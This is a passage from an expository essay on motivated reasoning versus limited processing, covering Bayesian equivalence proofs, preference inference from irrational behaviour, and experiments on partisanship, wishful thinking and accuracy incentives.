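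Hagenbach and Saucet varied whether the hidden fact was neutral or mattered to the receiver's self-image, and whether the sceptical conclusion was welcome. People were less sceptical than in the neutral version when the sceptical conclusion threatened their self-image, but no more sceptical when it flattered them. The second result does not fit the table above, in which hope also makes the founder think for longer when the facts are good. Perhaps a motive can make people stop reasoning early but cannot help them take steps they would not otherwise have managed.

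Hagenbach and Saucet propose two models that could produce such a pattern. In one, people reason all the way to the sceptical conclusion and then adjust their belief to a more pleasant one. In the other, they reason step by step, and what they want to believe determines how many steps they take.

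## Why the same behaviour fits both explanations

People tend to credit themselves when they succeed and blame circumstances when they fail. According to Kunda, early researchers assumed that people make these "self-serving attributions" because they want to think well of themselves. In the 1970s, critics replied that the experiments could all be explained without a motive. Given what people already believed about themselves, circumstances may have seemed the more plausible cause of a failure.

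An invented example shows how this could work. A product launch succeeds only if the founder is skilled and the market is good, and the market is good 70% of the time. The founder is 80% sure of being skilled, while an investor puts the chance at 20%. If the launch succeeds, both must conclude that the founder is skilled. If it fails, Bayesian updating gives these results:

| | Founder | Investor |
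|---|---|---|
| Founder is skilled, before the launch | 80% | 20% |
| Founder is skilled, after the failure | 55% | 7% |
| Market was bad, after the failure | 68% | 35% |

The founder now thinks the market was probably bad, and the investor is nearly certain that the founder lacks skill. Both have updated correctly from their priors. But a founder who reasoned badly because they wanted to be skilled could give the same answers.

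In 1982 the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Ariel Levi argued that attribution experiments could not decide the debate, because researchers could construct both kinds of explanation for any result. Suppose researchers found that people make more excuses when a task is important to them. A motive would explain this, but so would the fact that people prepare harder for important tasks, which gives them better grounds to expect success and to be surprised by failure. If some people blamed themselves instead, a motivational theorist could say that they wanted to seem modest.

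Tetlock and Levi called for evidence of effects that only a motive would produce. Kruglanski (2001), in *Motivation and Social Cognition*, thinks such evidence has since appeared. For example, people show physical arousal and feel bad when they meet information that contradicts an opinion they value. He also points out that Dale Miller and Michael Ross, who became known as uncompromising critics of the motivational view after a 1975 paper, each later produced some of the best evidence for it. But arousal is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it shows only that people mind being contradicted, and they could mind and still weigh the information correctly.

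Kunda tried to resolve the dispute by studying how a motive changes someone's reasoning. She thought the dispute had lasted so long partly because researchers had neglected this question. If a motive works by changing which memories and rules people use, then a motivated error always involves ordinary thinking too, and researchers can look for the step at which the motive enters. Tetlock took a similar approach to the accuracy motive. He found that people made less biased judgements if they learned that they would have to justify them, but only if they learned this before they saw the information. The motive must therefore have changed how they took the information in.

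Studying mechanisms does not remove all the ambiguity. Hutmacher and colleagues note that a person might forget an unwelcome fact because it is unpleasant, or remember it well in order to argue against it. If both are treated as motivated reasoning, a memory test can hardly provide evidence against it. A meta-analysis found that people remember welcome information better on average, but the effect was small and varied a lot between studies.

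### Two common political experiments

The same problem affects research on politics. *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) criticises two common experimental designs. In the first, called outcome switching, everyone reads about a study with the same methods, but the researchers vary whether its conclusion suits the reader's politics. In the second, called party cues, everyone reads the same information, but the researchers vary which side endorses it. In either design, a difference in people's responses does not by itself show that they are reasoning towards the answer their side prefers.

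Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Bayesian or biased?*, describe an outcome-switching experiment that Dan Kahan published in 2013. Participants took the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures how readily people think analytically. The researchers told them it was a test of open-minded and reflective thinking. Some participants then read that people who believe in climate change tend to score higher, and others read that sceptics do. Participants on the left rated the test as more valid when they had read that believers score higher, and those on the right rated it as more valid when they had read that sceptics do. The difference was largest among people who had scored highest on the test.

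A person with no political motive could respond in the same way, because anyone who is unsure of a source should trust it more when it agrees with them, as the founder did with the consultant. With the same figures, suppose someone is 80% sure that believers in climate change are the more open-minded group, and thinks the test is equally likely to be 80% accurate or useless. They should raise the chance that the test is accurate from 50% to 58% if believers score higher, and lower it to 39% if sceptics do.

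The calculation could also explain the larger difference among high scorers, if they hold firmer views. For someone who is 95% sure that believers are more open-minded, the two figures are 61% and 32%. High scorers might hold firmer views because they have read more, or because they are better at defending what they want to believe, and the experiment cannot show which.

Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, but it isolates the effect of a motive only if the treatment changes nothing else that affects people's answers. Switching the conclusion changes both whether people like it and whether it fits what they already believe, so random assignment does not separate the two explanations here.

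Party cues have the same flaw. Suppose a voter thinks their own party supports 70% of good proposals and 30% of bad ones, and that the other party does the reverse. The voter should then give a proposal that first seemed equally likely to be good or bad a 70% chance of being good if their own party supports it, and a 30% chance if the other party does. This 40-point difference can arise without loyalty if the voter believes their own party has better judgement. In one experiment reported in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025), an endorsement from a participant's own party affected voting intentions more than twice as much as a reason in favour of the proposal. Little and Nunnari point out that this effect could also come from rational inference.

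Voters may also follow their party because their capacity to process information is limited, and following the party saves them the work of studying the policy. Tappin and Mckay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, note that if this theory is right, the influence of a party cue should depend on how much policy information people have, how inclined they are to think hard, or both. Earlier studies had produced mixed results, and none had tested this prediction decisively.

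Both designs often ask people to rate information, but these ratings can be a poor guide to what people believe. Tappin and colleagues point out that the heavy coffee drinkers who doubted Kunda's caffeine article still substantially raised their estimates of their own risk.

### Trust in different sources

People who agree about how to weigh evidence can still disagree about whom to trust. Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, argue that such disagreement could also explain most of the evidence for motivated reasoning about climate change. They call this the observational equivalence problem, meaning that two explanations predict the same data, so the data can't show which is right.

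In one study, a message about the scientific consensus increased belief in human-caused climate change among Democrats and among Republicans who knew little about politics. It did not change the beliefs of Republicans who knew a lot. They may have resisted an unwelcome conclusion, or they may have had less confidence in climate scientists to begin with. In another study, each Republican read one of eight messages calling for government action on climate change. None of the messages increased their support, and three reduced it. Even this backlash can be explained without a directional motive. If you think a speaker is well informed but wants the opposite of what you want, it is sensible to do the reverse of what they advise.

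Druckman and McGrath propose a way to tell the two explanations apart in principle. Someone who wants to be accurate should judge the quality of evidence independently of their existing belief, whereas someone with a directional motive judges it by how well it fits that belief. This distinction is too strict, because the person assessing the Cognitive Reflection Test had no directional motive but was still right to doubt the test when the result seemed unlikely.

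The difference matters in practice because a message from a trusted source might persuade a sceptic who distrusts climate scientists, but may achieve nothing with one who is protecting a cherished belief. Druckman and McGrath conclude only that there is little clear evidence for or against motivated reasoning about climate change, not that such reasoning is rare.

Measuring people's wishes and beliefs separately may not show which explanation is right because, as Hutmacher and colleagues note, each can cause the other. People may believe that a policy works because they like it, or like it because they believe that it works.

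### A motive that looks exactly like a prior

In *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*, the political scientist Andrew Little proved that the equivalence is exact for one natural model of motivated reasoning. For anyone with a directional motive, there is a possible person without one who would hold identical beliefs after seeing any evidence. Little calls this second person a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent".

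The derivation takes only a few lines. Little (2022), in *Information Theory and Biased Beliefs*, supposes that a person's mind has access to the honest probability of each possibility, qᵢ, but that the person also likes believing some possibilities more than others. The number vᵢ measures how much they like believing possibility i. The person ends up with the beliefs pᵢ that maximize:

Σ vᵢ pᵢ − Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

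The first sum is the pleasure of the belief. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as the belief moves away from the honest one. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, at the best belief a small increase in any pᵢ must have the same effect on the total. That effect is vᵢ − log(pᵢ / qᵢ) − 1, and setting it equal to the same constant for every possibility gives:

pᵢ ∝ qᵢ × exp(vᵢ)

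So the person multiplies each honest probability by a factor that depends on how much they like that possibility, and rescales. With two possibilities, this is the earlier model in which a motive adds a fixed term to the log odds. After evidence E, the honest probability is itself proportional to the prior times the likelihood, so:

pᵢ ∝ [priorᵢ × P(E | i)] × exp(vᵢ) = [priorᵢ × exp(vᵢ)] × P(E | i)

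The right-hand side is ordinary Bayesian updating by someone whose prior is proportional to priorᵢ × exp(vᵢ). The argument holds for any evidence, so the two people will agree whatever they see.

Suppose a motive triples the odds a person gives a claim. One person has this motive and an honest prior of 0.5, or odds of 1 to 1. Another has no such motive and a prior of 0.75, or odds of 3 to 1.

| Evidence | Odds with the motive | Odds without it | Belief of both |
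|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 × 3 = 3 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Likelihood ratio of 2 | 1 × 2 × 3 = 6 | 3 × 2 = 6 | 0.86 |
| Likelihood ratio of 1/2 | 1 × 1/2 × 3 = 1.5 | 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 | 0.60 |

A researcher cannot tell the two people apart by asking for their beliefs beforehand, since both say 0.75. Showing them more evidence does not help either, because after ten pieces with a likelihood ratio of 1/2 each, both give the claim a probability of about 0.3%. The researcher could distinguish them only by finding out what their initial beliefs were based on and seeing that the motivated person's evidence supported no more than 0.5.

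The result also limits what researchers can conclude from a successful Bayesian model. Suppose they measure what partisans believe, give them new evidence, and find that everyone updates exactly as Bayes' rule requires. This would show that no motive had further distorted their response to the new evidence, but not that motives were absent, because wishes could have shaped the beliefs they started with. The motivated person in the table, for example, updates correctly on new evidence but is overconfident throughout.

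### What breaks the equivalence

The proof requires that the motive count only once, however much evidence arrives. A motive that acts again at each signal leads to different beliefs. Suppose two people start at 0.75 and see two signals, with likelihood ratios of 2 and 1/2. The signals cancel out, so a Bayesian returns to 0.75. If the other person's motive triples the odds again at each signal, their odds go from 3 to 18 and then to 27, a belief of 0.96.

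To match these beliefs, a Bayesian would have to assign the two signals likelihood ratios of 6 and 1.5, so that both favoured the claim. That is impossible if no other signal could have arrived, just as no prior could justify the gambler who grew surer of red after every spin of the roulette wheel. A Bayesian who thought a third signal was possible could still match the beliefs, so the researcher has to know which signals people thought they might see.

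The equivalence can also fail when one piece of information creates a motive that changes how people weigh the next. Suppose a voter thinks a proposal is equally likely to be good or bad, then learns that their own party supports it, with a likelihood ratio of 2, and reads a damaging fact about it, with a ratio of 1/4. In either order, a Bayesian would end at odds of 2 × 1/4 = 1/2, or a 33% chance that the proposal is good. The voter also ends at 33% if the fact comes first, because they give it full weight. If the endorsement comes first, the voter wants the proposal to be good, treats the fact as having a ratio of only 1/2, and ends at even odds, or 50%.

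Little and Nunnari base their experiments on this difference, but they accept that an order effect alone does not prove a motive. People remember the beginning and end of a list better than the middle, whatever they want to be true. Order also mattered in the particle filter, where someone with only a few hypotheses in mind might discard the right one early. Evidence that people are not Bayesian shows that different priors can't be the whole explanation, but it doesn't show whether the cause is a motive or limited processing.

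Some people may want certainty more than they want any particular answer. Kruglanski calls this a need for cognitive closure. In one of Little's models, a person who dislikes uncertainty raises the odds to a power greater than 1. A Bayesian who starts at 50% and sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 reaches odds of 2 to 1, or 67%. Someone who squares those odds reaches 4 to 1, or 80%. Bronnikov (2025), in *(Politically) Motivated Information Acquisition*, notes that when people care about the shape of their beliefs in this way, it is easy to find responses with no Bayesian equivalent. He considers such motives less plausible than ordinary ones. A citizen may want to believe that there will be peace, but is unlikely to take satisfaction in a particular probability of war, such as 0.87. A wish for certainty seems much more natural than that, though it can be hard to distinguish from overrating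 the evidence.

### What a choice reveals

Choices are even harder to interpret than beliefs, because they depend on both what people believe and what they want. Suppose the founder leaves a job worth 40 to start a company. This makes sense if the founder thinks there is an 80% chance of a success worth 100, for an expected utility of 80. It makes just as much sense if the founder accepts that the chance is 20% but values success at 400. Raising the salary offer until the founder agrees to stay would reveal the total of 80, but not the probability and value that produced it.

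A side bet could distinguish the two explanations. If the founder will pay up to $80 for a bet that returns $100 if the company succeeds, the 80% belief looks genuine. But this inference assumes that the founder makes no mistakes when betting and cares only about the money. Even a complete record of people's choices is not enough to tell the explanations apart without some assumption about how people err.

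Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, published in 2018. They divide an explanation of behaviour into a reward function, R, which represents what the agent wants, and a planner, p, which represents how the agent turns wants into actions, including any errors. An explanation fits if applying the planner to the reward produces the observed behaviour, π:

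p(R) = π

Here are five ways to explain the founder's decision to quit. The last three follow constructions that Armstrong and Mindermann use.

| What the founder wants | How the founder chooses | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Picks the best option, but overestimates the chance of success | Showing them the 20% figure |
| Independence, even at a lower income | Picks the best option, with accurate beliefs | Helping them to quit |
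| To keep the job | Always picks the option they want least | Stopping them from quitting |
| Nothing | Quits regardless of what they want | Nothing |
| To do exactly what they are doing | Picks the best option | Helping them to quit |

Watching the founder in other situations would not rule out the odder explanations, because each of them can be extended to cover every choice the founder would ever make. For example, someone who always does the opposite of what they want behaves exactly like someone who wants the opposite and always chooses correctly. Any set of wants is compatible with any behaviour, since one can always propose a planner that ignores the wants and produces the behaviour.

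Choosing the simplest explanation, as Occam's razor recommends, would probably not identify the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Any such pair also specifies the behaviour, so its program cannot be much shorter than the shortest program that describes the behaviour alone. "The founder wants nothing and does this" adds only a few fixed instructions to that program, so it is about as simple as an explanation can be. The true explanation is probably more complicated, because it also has to specify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes.

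Preferring simpler explanations does not even separate the true explanation from its exact opposite. In the opposite explanation, all the founder's wants are reversed, and the planner pursues the reverse of whatever wants it receives. The two reversals cancel, so the predicted behaviour is the same, and the two minus signs they require add almost nothing to the length of the program. An assistant that settled on the opposite explanation would work against everything the founder cared about, and nothing the founder did would contradict that explanation.

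Finding the shortest description of human behaviour might rule out some of the emptier explanations, but it would not by itself identify people's goals. A critic could argue that human behaviour is so varied that its shortest description probably contains a set of goals and a method for pursuing them, so we should look for the goals there. However, a short description need not divide into those two parts, and even if it did, someone would have to decide which part to call the goals. For example, a habit of buying lottery tickets could come from a taste for excitement or a failure to understand the odds.

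### Learning goals from imperfect people

People often work out correctly what others want because they start with assumptions. They assume that most people usually act in their own interests, that hurrying and drinking make mistakes more likely, and that someone who says "I wish I hadn't done that" is generally sincere. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and argue that observation alone cannot supply them. What people say does not solve the problem, because speech is also behaviour, and believing what people say they want requires an assumption about their honesty and self-knowledge.

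In artificial intelligence, inferring what an agent wants from what it does is known as inverse reinforcement learning. A common assumption is that people are *noisily rational*, so that they choose better options more often but not always. For two options, the usual formula is:

P(choose A) = exp(β × U(A)) / [exp(β × U(A)) + exp(β × U(B))]

Here β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If founders who face the same decision choose the company 73% of the time, β × [U(company) − U(job)] is about 1. The company could be better by 1 unit with β at 1, or by 10 units with β at 0.1. Assuming that β is positive rules out founders who always do the opposite of what they want. But all errors in the formula are random, so founders who are consistently overconfident would be mistaken for people who just like starting companies.

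Programs can infer preferences more accurately if they allow for specific errors. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016), Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman modelled people who have false beliefs or give in to temptation. Someone who prefers a vegetarian café may end up in a doughnut shop because it is on the way. A program that assumes rationality will infer that this person prefers doughnuts, while one that allows for temptation can infer the real preference, particularly if the person takes a longer route on other days to avoid the shop.

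In 2021, Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan showed in simulations that a program with the right model of a person's irrationality can sometimes learn more from that person than from a perfectly rational one. A rational person takes the better option whether it is slightly or far better, while someone whose mistakes depend on what is at stake also reveals how much they care. But when the program wrongly treated systematic errors as random noise, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour.

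Nobody has a complete list of human errors, so in 2019 Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to have a program learn them from data. They assumed that people plan in the same way across different tasks, and in one version they gave the program the goals for some of the tasks. Learning the errors worked better than assuming the wrong ones. However, it required an approximate planning method, which lost far more accuracy than the learning gained.

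Researchers still disagree about how accurate the model of a person has to be. Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Dragan showed in 2023 that, in the worst case, a tiny error in the model can lead to an arbitrarily large error about what the person wants. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, though, the error in the inferred goals grows only in proportion to the error in the model. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate were more pessimistic in 2024. They worked out exactly how far behaviour can depart from the assumed model before the inferred goals become badly wrong, and found that very small departures can be enough.

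## Experiments that try to separate motive from limited processing

A motive that acts each time people receive news differs from a prior belief, so experimenters can detect it by presenting news that gives a rational person no reason to change their beliefs. Experimenters can also randomly assign what people want to be true, so that it is unrelated to their prior beliefs. Researchers have recently tried both methods, and others have tested the rival explanation, limited processing, by paying people large sums to think harder.

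### News that should change nothing

In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2022) asked Americans questions with numerical answers on subjects that divide the parties, such as the murder rate at the end of Barack Obama's presidency. Participants gave the median of their beliefs, a guess they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. A computer then randomly picked one of two sources to comment on the guess. "True News" always reported correctly whether the answer was above or below the guess, and "Fake News" always reported the opposite. Participants saw the message but not the source, and judged the chance that it came from True News.

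Suppose a Democrat guesses 50 murders per million people and reads that the answer is lower. By the Democrat's own account, there is a 50% chance that the answer is lower, in which case True News sent the message, and a 50% chance that it is higher, in which case Fake News did. If both sources were equally likely beforehand, then:

P(True News | "lower") = (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5

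A message that the answer is higher also leaves the chance at 50%. This holds for people of any party and any prior, because the message refers to each person's own guess. People who generally underreact to evidence or cling to their priors should also treat the two messages alike.

The 897 participants who preferred one party and passed the attention checks rated news that suited their party as 9 percentage points more likely to be true, on average, than news that did not. The gap was clear on eight of the nine political topics and larger among stronger partisans. Their trust in news on neutral subjects, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, was between the two. A second experiment a year later gave the same results.

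In the model that treats a motive as an extra piece of evidence, this gap corresponds to a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2 in the party's favour. The founder's shift from 20% to 80% required a ratio of 16. A ratio of 1.2 would produce that shift only if it were applied again at each of about 15 updates.

Participants also trusted Fake News 6 points more than True News on political topics, though not on neutral ones. Fake News always pushes people further in the direction of their error. If a guess is too low, for example, it reports that the answer is lower still. Thaler reasons that these errors partly reflect what people want to believe, so people would welcome messages that reinforce them.

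The design rules out different priors as an explanation as long as the guesses are medians, but a small departure from the median could account for the whole 9-point gap. Suppose the Democrat thinks there is a 54.5% chance that the answer is below the guess. If the Democrat reasons soundly, they will give "lower" a 54.5% chance of being true and "higher" a 45.5% chance.

Thaler considers whether this could happen because people answer hastily, think again when they see the message, and only then arrive at their real, more partisan belief. Anchoring could have the same effect. The question about murders included the 2008 rate of 54 per million, and someone who started from that number and stopped adjusting too soon would give a guess closer to 54 than what they would believe on reflection.

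He replies that people spent no longer on welcome news than on unwelcome news (14.6 seconds against 14.8). But this explanation is consistent with similar times, because it implies that people would think again after either message. The times are evidence against the idea that hope makes people stop thinking early, at least in this task.

Some participants may have overstated their trust in messages that suited their party just to show support for it, since overstating by ten points cost them a cent at most. However, when half of the participants had a chance to revise their guesses, they followed messages that suited their party more readily than messages that did not. Thaler argues that participants who only wanted to show support would already have done so in their first guess and would have had no reason to go further. This is a reasonable argument, but a determined supporter could have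 shown support in both guesses.

### The same facts in a different order

Little and Nunnari tested whether people's judgments of real ballot proposals show order effects, which a Bayesian's would not. In their first study, 1,500 Americans considered six proposals, one of which would have introduced ranked-choice voting in Colorado. Every proposal had supporters and opponents among politicians in both parties, so the researchers could truthfully show either two Democrats in favour and two Republicans against, or the reverse. Participants also read one reason for or against the proposal, either before or after the endorsements.

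Participants said they were about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the proposal when their own party supported it and the other party opposed it than when the positions were reversed. If party loyalty had also changed how people read the reason, the endorsements should have had a larger effect when people saw them before the reason. The effect was 0.8 points smaller, a difference well within chance, and the data rule out an increase of more than about 1 point. People also remembered reasons that suited their party no better when they had seen the endorsements first.

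The estimate is precise, but reading a reason in favour rather than one against raised support by only about 5 points, which left little for party loyalty to change. If seeing the endorsements first led people to give a welcome reason 20% more weight and an unwelcome one 20% less, the order effect would be 20% of 5, or 1 point, about the smallest effect the study could have ruled out. The design also needs proposals on which the parties have no settled position, such as ranked-choice voting, and voters may defend their views on these less fiercely than their views on abortion.

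The second study left out the parties. Its 1,500 participants each wrote an argument about three different proposals, and the researchers randomly assigned them to argue for or against each one. A persuasive argument could earn a bonus. Participants learned which side to argue either before or after reading four pieces of information about the proposal.

| When people learned their side | Difference in final support between arguing for and against |
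|---|---|
| After the information | 7.1 points |
| Before the information | 11.8 points |

Both groups had to write an argument, so the effort of writing one cannot explain the extra 4.7 points, which came from learning one's side early. In an analysis they had not planned in detail, Little and Nunnari found that about half of this extra effect built up while people were reading. In the memory tests, people who knew their side in advance were slightly better at recalling facts that supported it, but the difference could have been due to chance.

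The study is good evidence that having to argue changes how people take in information, but weaker evidence that they *wanted* to believe their side. Someone who has to write a case for a proposal will sensibly look for material they can use, and may later forget to correct for having read selectively. That would be a processing error, and it wouldn't require any wish to believe the proposal. Little and Nunnari cite an experiment by Zhang and Rand that fits this explanation, in which paying people to attend to particular information had a similar effect to giving them a side to argue. A founder who spends a week preparing a pitch could become more optimistic in the same way.

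### Giving people something to dread

A more direct test is to make one answer unpleasant. Gelpí and colleagues did this in a task of diagnosing a disease from two conflicting tests, and compared models of both explanations, motive and limited processing, on the same data. Their limited-processing models were particle filters that tracked 2, 10 or 100 hypotheses at a time. The motivated versions try welcome hypotheses more often than they should when generating new ones.

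The first study had 314 participants and gave them no reason to prefer any disease. The filter with two hypotheses fitted best. The data were about nine times as probable under that model as under exact Bayesian updating, and four to five times as probable as under a filter with ten hypotheses. In the condition where the test results should have made everyone more certain of their first view, 45% of people became more certain, compared with 31% in a control group, but average confidence rose no more than in the control group. Limited thinking made people in this study polarize less than they should have, although critics of human reasoning usually blame it for polarization.

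In the second study, 1,206 people read about a problem in their home state, such as acid lakes, which had four possible causes in two categories. For about half the participants, dealing with one category of causes would raise their tax burden by 5%. The tax had no detectable effect on how people revised their beliefs. A two-hypothesis model without a motive again fitted best, and the data were more than 200 times as probable under it as under any model that included a motive.

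The tax probably didn't give anyone much of a motive, because both the lake and the bill were fictional. A real 5% rise would cost someone who pays $10,000 a year in tax another $500, which is enough to resent. People in the tax group rated the remedies 17.5 points more likely to affect them than people in the other group did, which shows that they noticed the cost but not that they dreaded it. They may also have wanted the lake fixed, which would have given them a reason to avoid a comforting misdiagnosis. In an exploratory analysis, the people in the tax group who found the issue most relevant to them moved slightly *towards* the expensive answer.

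The models also described only how people moved from their first estimate to their second. Participants learned about the tax before giving their first estimate, so a wish could have affected their starting point without showing up in the comparison. Starting points did vary with politics. Liberals and moderates were more inclined to blame acid lakes and soil on human activity than on natural causes, while conservatives favoured neither. That could reflect what each group wanted to be true, or just what each had read about pollution. The study gives decent evidence that people consider very few hypotheses at once, but little evidence about what a strong wish would do.

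Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, threatened 60 people in Amsterdam with electric shocks, set to a strength that each person had rated between 7 and 9 on a ten-point pain scale. On each trial, a striped patch flashed on a screen for 150 milliseconds, and the person had to decide whether it tilted left or right. In some blocks of trials a left tilt meant a one-in-three chance of a shock within the next eight seconds, and in others a right tilt did. The person's answer had no effect on the shock, and accuracy earned money, so the best policy was to report what they had seen.

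People identified 72.3% of the harmless patterns correctly, but only 68.6% of the patterns that threatened a shock. Three online experiments then replaced the shock with a loss of money:

| Task | People | Threat | Accuracy lost when the pattern was threatening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of one tilt | 60 | Shock | 4.1 points |
| Direction of one tilt | 221 | Loss of £0.10 or £5 | 16.5 points |
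| Overall direction of eight tilts | 426 | Loss of £1 | 4.3 points |
| Whether more dots are red or blue | 407 | Loss of £1 | 8.5 points |

The researchers switched which pattern was threatening, so neither prior beliefs nor a habit of answering "left" can explain the gap. Fear that only made people clumsy would have reduced accuracy equally for both patterns, because nobody knew before looking which one would appear. In all four experiments, the gap was wider when the patterns were harder to tell apart. People made mistakes because their eyesight or attention was limited, and the threat biased those mistakes in one direction.

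People who had no idea what they had seen may still have chosen the nicer answer without believing it. Both answers were equally likely to win them the bonus, so choosing the pleasant one did not reduce their chance of winning. The shock experiment partly addresses this possibility, because it also paid people to state their confidence accurately, and someone who was only guessing should have said 50%. On average, people put the chance that they had seen a shock pattern at 48.6%, when the true rate was 50%. This shift is reliable but small, and the online experiments did not measure confidence, though one of them produced a gap four times as wide.

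The effect also depended on the threat of a loss. In a fifth experiment, 300 people started with £16 and lost 50p whenever one of the patterns appeared. Another 300 started with nothing and gained 50p whenever one appeared. Both groups could expect to end up with £8. The people who could lose money leaned towards the welcome answer by about 14 points, but those who could gain money leaned away from it by about 5.

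Engelmann and colleagues suggest that some people in the second group were hedging: if they reported the disappointing pattern, they could still win the accuracy bonus when the gain did not come. Consistent with this, the reversal was small and not statistically significant among people who said they liked taking risks. The loss group also reported more anxiety, which the researchers think drives the effect. If so, wanting something is not enough to distort a belief, and a founder who fears losing a house may be more prone to wishful thinking than one who hopes to buy a second.

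### Whether skill with numbers makes bias worse

If wishes work through reasoning, as Kunda proposed, then people who reason well might be better at reaching the conclusions they want. Dan Kahan and colleagues tested this in a well-known study of "motivated numeracy", in which about 1,100 Americans interpreted a small table of invented results. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* illustrates the problem with these figures:

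| | Crime rose | Crime fell | Share in which crime rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Cities without gun control | 107 | 21 | 84% |

The right comparison is between the proportions in the last column, which participants had to work out for themselves. Crime rose in a smaller share of the cities with gun control, so these figures support gun control. A common mistake is to compare 223 with 107 and conclude that gun control increases crime. Swapping the headings "rose" and "fell" reverses the correct answer without changing the arithmetic.

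Kahan and colleagues reported that people who were good with numbers interpreted a table about a skin cream more accurately than others did. With a table about guns, skill helped mainly when the correct answer suited the person's politics, so the most numerate people were also the most divided. Lack of ability cannot explain that pattern by itself, since more ability should mean fewer errors on both sides.

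Selective checking might explain the result without any desire for a particular conclusion. If the quick answer suggests that gun control doesn't work, someone who firmly believes it does will be surprised, look again and, if they are good with numbers, notice the proportions. An opponent gets the answer they expected and moves on. Checking only surprising results is a sensible way to save effort, and it would help numerate people most because they are the ones who can find the mistake.

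The claim that numerical skill makes politically motivated reasoning worse now looks doubtful. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, repeated the test on five contentious issues with a large sample chosen to represent the US population. People were again more accurate when the correct answer suited their politics, even after the researchers allowed for their prior beliefs. But numerate people were more accurate than others whether or not the answer suited them, so the effect of skill on the bias did not replicate. Allowing for prior beliefs makes selective checking a less likely explanation of the remaining bias, although a survey can measure only roughly how firmly someone believes something.

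*COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, published in 2022, found no political bias. In problems about masks, vaccines, lockdowns and the drug hydroxychloroquine, 1,114 Democrats and Republicans gave correct answers at almost the same rates. In some problems, though, people of both parties did much better with one version than with the version in which the effect was reversed. Expectations or wishes shared by both parties could explain this difference, and a comparison between the parties would not detect either.

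### Paying for the right answer

All these experiments test whether people's wishes affect their judgment. The computational explanation needs a separate test, and the obvious one is to pay people for accuracy. If people make mistakes because careful thought is not worth the effort, a large enough reward should reduce those mistakes.

In *Cognitive Biases* (2023), Enke, Gneezy and colleagues offered such rewards to 1,236 students in Nairobi. Everyone first answered two questions for no bonus, then two questions of another kind with a bonus for a correct answer. Depending on the session, the bonus was either 130 Kenyan shillings (about $1.30) or 13,000 shillings (about $130). The larger bonus was more than the median student's monthly income.

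The problems were standard ones from research on biases, and nobody had a reason to want a particular answer. In one, 1% of women aged 40 have breast cancer. A scan is positive for 80% of the women who have it and for 9.6% of those who do not. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of them test positive. About 95 of the other 990 also test positive. The probability that a woman with a positive scan has cancer is therefore 8 / 103, or about 8%. Most people give a much higher figure because they neglect how rare the disease is. Some students saw this problem as percentages and others as counts with a diagram.

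In another problem, people chose which cards to turn over to test a rule, such as that every even-numbered card has a green back. In an easier version, they chose which people in a bar to check for underage drinking. The Cognitive Reflection Test used questions that each had a tempting wrong answer.

| Problem | Extra time with the large bonus | Correct with the small bonus | Change with the large bonus |
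|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive reflection | 35% | 38% | +10 points |
| Rare disease or event, as percentages | 47% | 11% | −3 points |
| Rare disease or event, as counts | 52% | 25% | +8 points |
| Cards, abstract rule | 30% | 19% | −5 points |
| Cards, under-age drinkers | 28% | 59% | +3 points |

Only the improvement in cognitive reflection was statistically significant. In another task, students estimated quantities after seeing an irrelevant number. Raising that number by 10 raised their estimates by 4.9 with the small bonus and by 5.1 with the large one. Across all tasks, the large bonus increased the time spent by about 40%. Sixty-eight people with experience of experimental economics had predicted, on average, that each increase in pay would improve performance by about a quarter.

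The students did try harder, so a lack of effort cannot be the main reason for their errors, but a lack of capacity still could be. Someone who does not see that the 990 healthy women belong in the calculation can spend twice as long on it and get the same wrong answer. They need a method, and offering them a month's income does not teach them one. The exception fits this explanation. In one of the reflection questions, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 shillings more than the ball. The first answer that comes to mind is that the ball costs 10. Effort helps here because the students already know how to add, so anyone who checks will find that the bat would then cost 110 and the pair 120, and will soon arrive at 5.

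Alternatively, the students may not have known they were wrong. On a scale from 0 to 7, their average confidence was 5.3 for the problems about rare diseases and events and 6.2 for the card problems, although most answers to the abstract version of the card problem were wrong. People who think they have the answer have no reason to look for a new method, however large the bonus. Telling them their first answer was wrong and then offering the bonus again would help show whether they could have done better.

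Enke and colleagues also argue that their results reject the resource-rational account of anchoring, in which people adjust further from an anchor when accuracy is worth more, but this claim is slightly too strong. The anchor's pull was 0.49 with the small bonus, and the margin of error allows for a fall of up to about 0.14, or nearly 30%, with the large one. In the older experiment on rewards for accuracy, the stepwise model had predicted a 42% reduction and the actual reduction was 8%. A 42% reduction would have shown up in Nairobi, but an 8% reduction could easily have gone undetected.

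Money had much the same effect when people wanted to see a particular answer. Engelmann and colleagues raised the bonus for accuracy as much as 200-fold, from £0.05 to £10. People took longer and reported concentrating harder, but this could not bring back an image they had seen only briefly. In the first three experiments, they became neither more accurate nor less inclined to see the harmless pattern.

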